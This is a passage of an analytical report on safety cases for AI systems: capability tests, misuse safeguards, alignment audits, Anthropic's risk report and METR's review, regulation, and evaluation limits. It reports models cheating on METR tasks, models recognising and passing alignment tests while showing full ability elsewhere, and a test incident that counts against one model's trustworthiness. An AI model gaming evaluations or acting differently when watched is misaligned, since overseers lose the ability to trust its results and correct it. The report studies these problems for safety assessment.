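The UK institute's 2026 results show how quickly the gap can close. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended test network until Claude Mythos Preview did in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, the much harder network described earlier. In December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy on every completed run.

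Nobody could now use Zero Energy as evidence that these models can't carry out such an attack, even allowing for the set-up error that gave them extra access. OpenAI doesn't try to, and puts both models in its "Critical" category for cyber risk. The institute considers that rating justified.

An inability argument can also fail without any dramatic success by the model, because the available tests are no longer hard enough to show its limits. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate demanding research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on trends from earlier models and on seeing Mythos 5 misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success. These are reasonable grounds for a forecast, but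 they are much weaker evidence of inability than a test the model clearly fails.

### Safeguards against misuse

Once a model has a dangerous capability, the developer can argue that few people will be able to use that capability. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues propose hiring experts to attack the safeguards, measuring how much effort it takes to get past them, and estimating how many real attackers would give up.

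Suppose that 100 people a year would get dangerous help from a model without safeguards, and that the safeguards take so much effort to evade that 95 of them give up. Five succeed. But somebody occasionally publishes a method that anyone can copy, and until the developer fixes it, the safeguards stop nobody. The speed of the fix then matters as much as the strength of the safeguards:

```
successes per year = 100 × share of year open + 5 × share of year protected

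four published methods, each fixed in 3 days:  12 days open  ->  about 8
one known gap that lasts 11 months:           335 days open  ->  about 92
```

The second case is extreme because it assumes that every attacker knows about the gap, but long gaps do occur. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the document of that name, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material. Anthropic also raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though still to no higher than "low". A safety case based only on the classifier's strength would have missed this gap. It also needs evidence that the classifier is switched on and covers all the traffic.

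Anyone who steals a model's files or downloads an open-weight model can run it without the safeguards on the developer's servers. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to rely mostly on showing that the model is incapable of causing the harm in question. That has to remain true after release, because better tools can make the model more capable and nobody can recall the copies.

### Can developers trust the model itself?

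Filters aimed at users don't establish what a model might do on its own initiative. The developer also needs to argue either that the model is **aligned**, meaning that its aims and behaviour match what the developer intends, or that other controls would catch it if it were not.

OpenAI describes three sources of evidence in *How we measure alignment* (2026). It runs fixed tests for known problems, monitors models during training and use, and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. The fixed tests can show whether an old problem has come back, while monitoring and audits are more likely to find unexpected problems.

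An audit that finds nothing is only informative if the auditors would have found a problem had there been one. One way to check is to train some models to misbehave and see whether auditors who don't know the details can catch them. If they catch ten out of ten, we can be 95 per cent confident that their detection rate is above 74 per cent. Suppose an assessor thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a new model had a serious hidden flaw. A clean audit with a detection rate of 74 per cent would reduce this to just under 3 per cent. But that assumes the real flaw would be as easy to find as the planted ones, and a flaw that arises naturally in a more capable model may be harder to find.

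The July incident at the UK institute is direct evidence against a broad claim that Mythos 5 is trustworthy. It doesn't show that the cyber safeguards on generally released models such as Fable 5 fail, because those safeguards were off during the test, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes. But the incident means that a safety case for Mythos 5 has to rely more on such safeguards, or on the limits of the model's abilities. Evaluation awareness makes it harder to interpret the opposite result, in which a model behaves well in every test.

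### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

The closest thing to a reviewed safety case for a general-purpose model is a series of reports from Anthropic. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a practice run. It concluded that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of actions that could contribute to a catastrophe. METR reviewed the pilot after seeing an unredacted draft (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

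The full version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long. Its section on misalignment contains eight claims. The table shortens them and matches them to the arguments above.

| Anthropic's claim | Type of argument |
|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Inability |
| 2. Known misalignment is expected to do little harm | Trustworthiness |
| 3. Severe misalignment that is pervasive but unknown is very unlikely | Trustworthiness |
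| 4. Severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is expected to do little harm | Trustworthiness |
| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Safeguards |
| 6. They are somewhat likely to prevent one from unknown, pervasive misalignment | Safeguards |
| 7. The list of threats is good enough | Completeness of the hazards |
| 8. There is little risk that someone has deliberately made the model misaligned | Security |

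This has the structure of a safety case, including a section on what could be wrong with it. The possible problems Anthropic lists include stronger covert capabilities than it believes the models have, sudden changes as models get larger, and more evaluation awareness than it has detected. The overall rating for misalignment was "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from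 the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So the reviewers accepted the conclusion but not most of the argument for it. METR gave less weight to claims 2 to 6, which concern alignment and safeguards, than to the models' limits. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on evidence of those limits, which is running out faster than the other kinds. If the next model is much more capable, Anthropic can't keep the "low" rating without better evidence for the other claims.

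The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check the underlying data. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the conclusions didn't change. No regulator was waiting for the result, and the company was already using the models during the period the report covered, February to July.

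METR had reached a similar verdict on another part of Anthropic's February report, about models automating research. METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in that report. It agreed because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have accepted a safety case that didn't support it. The quality varies between reports, however. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, found the evidence generally clear.

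The August report also shows how hard it is to tell whether a model has crossed a capability limit. Anthropic publicly said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2. METR later estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other plausible assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. A measurement this uncertain can't support a claim that depends on the speed-up being below 2.

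### Can anyone put a number on confidence?

Words such as "low" and "somewhat likely" are too vague for decision-makers, so some researchers want safety cases to state a probability that the top claim is true. This is easy to calculate if the probabilities of the claims that support it are known. Suppose a case needs five claims, and the assessor is 95 per cent sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five hold is 77 per cent. If they are not, it could be as low as 75 per cent, when no two claims can fail together, or as high as 95 per cent, when they all fail together.

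The opposite problem arises when several pieces of evidence support one claim. In its claim 3, Anthropic calls a certain kind of misalignment "very unlikely", but the four arguments for the claim support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them can justify the stronger wording if they are independent. If the starting probability is 20 per cent and each argument halves the odds, four independent arguments reduce it to 1.5 per cent, but four versions of the same argument reduce it only to 11 per cent. Anthropic's arguments from earlier models' good records and from its tests of the current models are not fully independent, because a model that recognises tests could undermine both.

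Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to measure confidence in a safety case rigorously in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), using an inability argument about cyber misuse. They had language models play a panel of experts who estimate the probability of each basic claim and revise their estimates after seeing the others'. This makes the procedure easier to repeat, but the estimates may still be wrong, particularly if the models share the same blind spots. The researchers found it hard to put a number on confidence, but thought that trying improved the safety case.

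Graydon and Holloway (2017) are more sceptical. In *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments*, they reviewed methods from other industries and showed that these methods can give implausible answers. Supporters had mostly illustrated them with examples and rarely tested whether the numbers were trustworthy. Graydon and Holloway advise against basing decisions about critical systems on these techniques until someone has validated them.

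There is a further difficulty with very small risks. Take the threshold that Buhl and colleagues used, a one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophe a year. Even if a perfect argument would reduce the risk to zero, the argument might contain a mistake:

```
total risk = chance the argument is wrong × risk if it is wrong

0.01 × risk if wrong < 0.0000001
       risk if wrong < 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 a year
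```

An assessor who is 99 per cent sure of the argument still has to show, by some other means, that the risk would be below 1 in 100,000 a year if the argument is wrong. Even 99 per cent confidence is very optimistic for a new kind of model. Numbers seem more useful for finding the weakest claims than for giving the whole case a single figure.

### What the law requires of these developers

No major jurisdiction requires a complete safety case for a general-purpose model. The main rules in early December 2026 are these:

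| Rules | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 training operations | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026; models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| California's SB 53, for developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the fullest duties for those with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of risk assessments; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
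| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report an incident | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, for the largest models | Assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life | In force since 22 January 2026, with a grace period for fines |

The EU comes closest to asking for a safety case. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which requires them to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of these models and justify why the remaining risks are acceptable. They don't need approval before releasing a model, but the Commission can later order them to restrict or withdraw it.

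In California, a large developer must publish its framework and follow it, but it largely decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues explain why such a framework falls short of a safety case. It might require extra protection once a model passes a certain test, but a safety case must also explain why a model that fails the test is safe enough.

### What a product maker can take from its supplier

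If the company behind the medical sorter buys its model from a developer with an excellent risk report, very little of that report helps to show that the sorter will recognise an urgent request. "Low risk" in the report means a low risk of catastrophe, and a model could meet that standard while missing one heart attack in ten.

A supplier's safeguard can create a hazard in the product. A patient might write that they have taken too many tablets, and a filter designed to prevent self-harm might block the message. The sorter would then produce no label for one of the day's most urgent requests. The design in the example deals with this by putting unlabelled requests at the top of the list. The company would still have to test it with messages about overdoses, because the supplier would count this block as a success when measuring how well the filter works.

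| Evidence from the supplier | What the product maker can use it for | What the product maker still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmark scores | Choosing a model to try | Performance on the product's own task and users |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Judging whether customers could misuse an open-ended product | That the product's own tools don't add a dangerous capability |
| Tests of safeguards | Claims about misuse, if the same safeguards are running | That they work in the product and don't block legitimate use |
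| Alignment tests and audits | Finding behaviour to look for, especially in an agent | That the agent behaves acceptably with the product's permissions |
| Security measures and incident reports | Claims about the supply chain | That somebody at the company reads the reports and acts on them |

How much evidence the product maker needs from the supplier depends on what the product lets the model do. The sorter can output only three labels, so a misaligned model could do harm only by choosing the wrong one. The trial measures how often that happens, provided the model behaves the same way in use. An agent that can change prescriptions could cause harm in more ways than its maker can test, so the maker would have to rely more on the supplier's evidence of alignment, which METR found to be the weaker part of Anthropic's case. Limiting the agent's permissions would be safer, for example by requiring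 a pharmacist to approve each change.

EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to give product makers that build on them enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do, although free open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, a product maker will also need a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply. Neither rule requires the supplier to test the model for the product maker's particular use, so the maker of the sorter would still have to find its own 299 urgent requests.

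## Is missing evidence or missing capability the tighter limit on use?

If the company behind the medical sorter tests it on 299 urgent requests and it misses 20, the company needs a better model. If nobody runs the test, the sorter may already be good enough, but nobody can know. If the sorter misses none and medical practices still won't use it, neither a better model nor another trial will help.

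The same three outcomes are possible for any claim in a safety case:

| Is there an adequate test? | What happens | What limits use |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The system fails it | Capability or reliability |
| No | Nobody knows whether the system would pass | Evidence |
| Yes | The system passes and still goes unused | Something else, such as liability, cost or working practices |

This sorting was devised for this report and isn't an established method. A test counts as adequate if it could show that the system meets the claim's acceptance criterion. That requires realistic tasks, sound scoring and enough trials on the current version of the system. One product can appear in all three rows because it may pass the test for one claim and have no test for another.

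A missing test can also hide a bad system. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate when the company validated it. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. The better evidence showed that the tool wasn't good enough to use.

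Evidence is the tighter limit only if many of the untested systems would pass. If 100 products are waiting for a test and 80 would pass it, the missing test is holding back 80 useful products. If only 10 would pass, capability is the main problem. Nobody has these figures for any regulated sector, so the answer has to come from less direct evidence.

### Models that improve faster than evaluators can test them

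The argument that evidence is the tighter limit draws on METR's **time horizon**, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons now double about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. Public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

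At that pace, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. A trial of the sorter would take a year if it had to include both winter infections and summer allergies. The company would finish with good evidence about an old model, and would have to repeat most of the work before switching to a new one.

The most capable models are the hardest to measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web page that collects METR's figures, reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set take humans 16 hours or more. According to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and had estimated the rest. As a result, METR's time-horizon estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

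Cheating by models makes the measurements less reliable. According to Metavert, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is awkward for a safety case, which depends on how capable a model is now and very little on its rate of improvement.

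Harder tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million. Public models can already do 27-hour tasks, so the new ones might stay hard enough for only a few months. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent would take 299 tasks, and at the same price per task the human attempts would cost about $6 million.

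A safety case doesn't always require data on how long humans take, but it does require correct answers, and checking four days of work is also slow. Nobody seems to have published the full cost of evaluating a leading model alongside the cost of developing it. $6 million would be a small expense for the largest AI companies but prohibitive for a firm that sells software to general practices.

This argument has an important weakness. METR's difficulty in finding hard enough tasks is a serious problem for claims about dangerous capabilities, because a saturated test can't show that a model is unable to do something. It is much less of a problem for a narrow product. If the claim is that a detector reliably finds stop signs, the developer wants a perfect score on a good test.

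### Half the time is not good enough

Few regulators would accept a system that fails half the time, however long its tasks are. METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, which is roughly four to ten times shorter. Both figures come from a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task, and extending the curve gives a rough idea of what happens at 99 per cent:

```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / 50% horizon)^b)

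Claude Opus 4.6:  50% horizon = 720 minutes, 80% horizon = 70 minutes
                  b = ln 4 / ln (720 / 70) ≈ 0.6
                  99% horizon = 720 / 99^(1/b) ≈ 0.3 minutes
```

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon, from the extended curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 70 minutes | About 20 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | About 3 minutes |
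| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | About 3 minutes |

Opus 4.6 has nearly twice Gemini's horizon at 50 per cent but a shorter one at 80 per cent. The error ranges overlap, so Gemini may not be the more reliable model. But a company that chose its model by the 50 per cent figure could easily pick the wrong one.

The last column is only a rough guide. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that between 2 and 30 minutes, the length of a task makes almost no difference to how hard it is for AI. The simple curve does not account for this, so the true 99 per cent horizons could be quite different.

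METR's data also suggests reliability is improving. The 80 per cent horizon has grown at about the same rate as the 50 per cent one. If the 99 per cent horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from three minutes to a working day in a little over two years.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues are less optimistic in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two benchmarks. One has 165 general tasks that require browsing the web and handling files. The other has 26 airline customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made some tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were.

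They measured consistency separately from success. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, one that succeeds four times scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because an operator can keep a predictable agent away from the tasks it can't do.

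Over the 24 months, accuracy rose quickly but overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the general ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when somebody reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The results on confidence are particularly relevant to human supervision. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that when they report 80 per cent confidence, they are right closer to 80 per cent of the time. But an agent that is right on 80 per cent of tasks could report 80 per cent confidence every time and be perfectly calibrated, and its supervisor would still not know which answers to check. On the general tasks, agents had not become noticeably better at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and some of the newest had become worse.

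METR's trend is compatible with these results because a model can succeed on more tasks of a given length while remaining just as erratic on tasks at the edge of its ability. Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and the newest models they tested are no longer the best available. Their results are good evidence that reliability doesn't automatically improve as fast as accuracy, but they can't show how reliable a current model would be in a hospital.

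A model can also be unreliable because it guesses when it lacks a fact, so the model that answers more questions correctly may be the worse choice. Suppose a pharmacist asks two models the same 100 questions. The first answers 60 correctly and guesses wrongly on 24. The second answers only 50 correctly, but it guesses wrongly on just two and responds "I don't know" to the other 48. The second model is less capable but much safer for many regulated uses.

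A fixed reliability standard such as 99 per cent ignores the fact that humans are unreliable too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead estimates the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the ordinary 50 per cent horizon over the same period. The comparison with testers probably makes the models look better than they are, because the testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task. Still, if the acceptance criterion is to do at least as well as a person, some models may meet it long before they reach 99 per cent.

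### Liability, working practices and institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than capability will. For example, even if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials still take years, so they want researchers to ask how to make testing faster, such as through simulation.

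By the sorting used here, though, a slow clinical trial counts as a shortage of evidence, because the drug may work and the trial is how people find out. Their example of self-driving cars fits the third row better, because they describe public resistance to cars that are already safer than human drivers.

Unclear liability is more likely to be a separate limit. Members of the UK's commission on AI in healthcare agreed in November 2025 that it was "a significant blocker" to adoption, according to MHRA's *Summary minutes*. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may not know whether they, the hospital or the manufacturer will have to pay. Responses summarised in MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) were split between all three.

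Some of this can change without new technology or testing. The commission's final report recommends that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers set out each side's responsibilities, according to HTN. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, published guidance on AI and liability alongside that report.

But whether anyone will accept liability also depends on evidence. Suppose a product handles 100,000 cases a year, and each serious failure costs £50,000 in compensation. If an insurer knows that the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, it expects one claim a year. If the evidence shows only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, there could be up to 100 claims, costing £5 million. Even with a clear contract, nobody may want to accept a liability that uncertain.

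Radiology is the best-known case of AI spreading more slowly than expected. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. Hospitals still train and employ them. In *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*, Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, says AI has not yet fulfilled its potential in the field and blames gaps in regulation.

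The college represents radiologists, so it may be more inclined to blame regulation than its own members' habits. Its explanation also overlaps with the argument about evidence. Harden particularly welcomed the plans for monitoring AI devices in use, because good monitoring would give doctors the confidence to use them (MHRA quotes the full statement). Doctors without that confidence may be reacting sensibly to a lack of evidence. For example, the public summaries for AI devices cleared in the United States give them little information.

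An accurate tool can also fail to help because reading the scan isn't what takes the most time. If a patient spends four hours in an emergency department and a radiologist spends ten minutes on the scan, software that halves the reading time saves five minutes. It could save far more by moving urgent scans to the front of a long queue, but only if the hospital reorganises its work to act on the result.

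For this reason, a trial has to measure what happens to patients as well as whether the software is right. Several English and Scottish hospital organisations are testing SAMURAI-CT, which looks for serious findings in head scans. According to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation*, the aim is to cut discharge times by more than 20 per cent. If the software finds the right abnormalities but discharge times don't change, working practices are probably the limit.

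To put a product in the third row, somebody has to show that it passed an adequate test. Many accounts of slow institutions omit this step. Low use alone doesn't show that hospitals are too cautious about AI products, though they may well be too cautious about some.

### Can better models improve the evidence?

Capability and evidence aren't independent, because evaluators can use AI to do some of the testing. A model can write thousands of variations on a roadworks scenario, run them in a simulator and keep the ones in which the car crashes. It can also reword the instructions for every task, rename database fields or make a tool fail, which would supply the constantly changing tests that Rabanser and colleagues recommend.

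Models can also write long mathematical proofs that a computer checks. In the nuclear example, an AI could try to prove that the limiter's software never allows a flow outside 40 to 60 litres per second. Engineers wouldn't have to trust the AI, since a separate program would check every step. They would still have to establish that 40 to 60 is the safe range, and that the pump carries out the software's commands.

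AI helps less when there is no simple way to check the answer. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones. Their first tests had leading AI agents produce research papers, which expert reviewers rejected.

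Much of the work in a safety case involves judgments that no program can verify, such as whether a list of hazards is complete or whether a patient who vaguely described back pain needed urgent care. Better models may therefore produce far more test cases without providing more reliable answers to score them against.

Better models also make some existing evidence less trustworthy. Three researchers publishing with METR had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the surroundings looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that can do this could behave well in alignment tests and still show its full ability in capability tests.

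Cheating also inflates ordinary measurements of success. On METR's tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. At that rate, a measured success rate of 50 per cent would mean a true rate of 42 per cent or lower. A scorer this unreliable can't support a claim that a system fails less than once in 100 attempts.

Errors in a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Other researchers found mistakes in 24 of the airline benchmark's original 50 tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, accuracy rose and most agents' confidence matched their results better. Some agents had looked overconfident because the answer key marked their correct answers wrong, so the apparent lack of capability was partly a lack of good evidence.

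### Which limit is tighter in each sector?

The table sorts uses from earlier sections in this way. The entries are judgements, and a new trial or a new model could change any of them.

| Use | Tighter limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis on city streets | Something else | The injury record is strong, so permits, costs and public acceptance probably matter more |
| Driverless taxis on California's freeways | Reliability | Waymo's cars entered closed roadworks even after a correction |
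| Sorting patients' requests by urgency | Evidence | A good trial is feasible, but published tests are far too small |
| Reading medical scans | Varies by product | Some products lack good studies, and others may not fit the way hospitals work |
| Adjusting a nuclear process within safe limits | Capability | The AI has to do better than a conventional controller, which the operator can test |
| Acting as a reactor's only protection | Evidence, and probably reliability | There are too few realistic faults to test on, and Adelard doubts that AI components can be reliable enough |
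| Agents that do varied work unsupervised | Reliability | Tests exist, and agents are still inconsistent on them |
| Ruling out catastrophic harm from a general-purpose model | Evidence | Models are outgrowing some tests and recognising others |

In the last row, more capability makes the safety case harder to make, because METR's main reason for accepting that Anthropic's models posed low risk was that their capabilities were limited.

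The last row also shows that missing evidence doesn't always hold back use. Developers already sell general-purpose models without an approved safety case, and a British company might be able to sell the sorter without an outside check of its tests. Missing evidence limits use only where a regulator, an insurer or a customer can refuse a product because of it. Elsewhere, people use the product, and nobody knows how large the risk is.

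Where somebody can refuse a product, missing evidence is likely to become the tighter limit more often as models improve, because it often takes a larger test to show that a system is good than to show that it is bad. A sorter that misses 5 per cent of urgent requests has a 92 per cent chance of missing at least one in a sample of 50. Three GPs could find those 50 among 2,500 requests with about 125 hours of reading between them. If the sorter misses none, the company knows only that the miss rate is probably below 6 per cent, and it still has to find 249 of the 299 urgent requests it needs.
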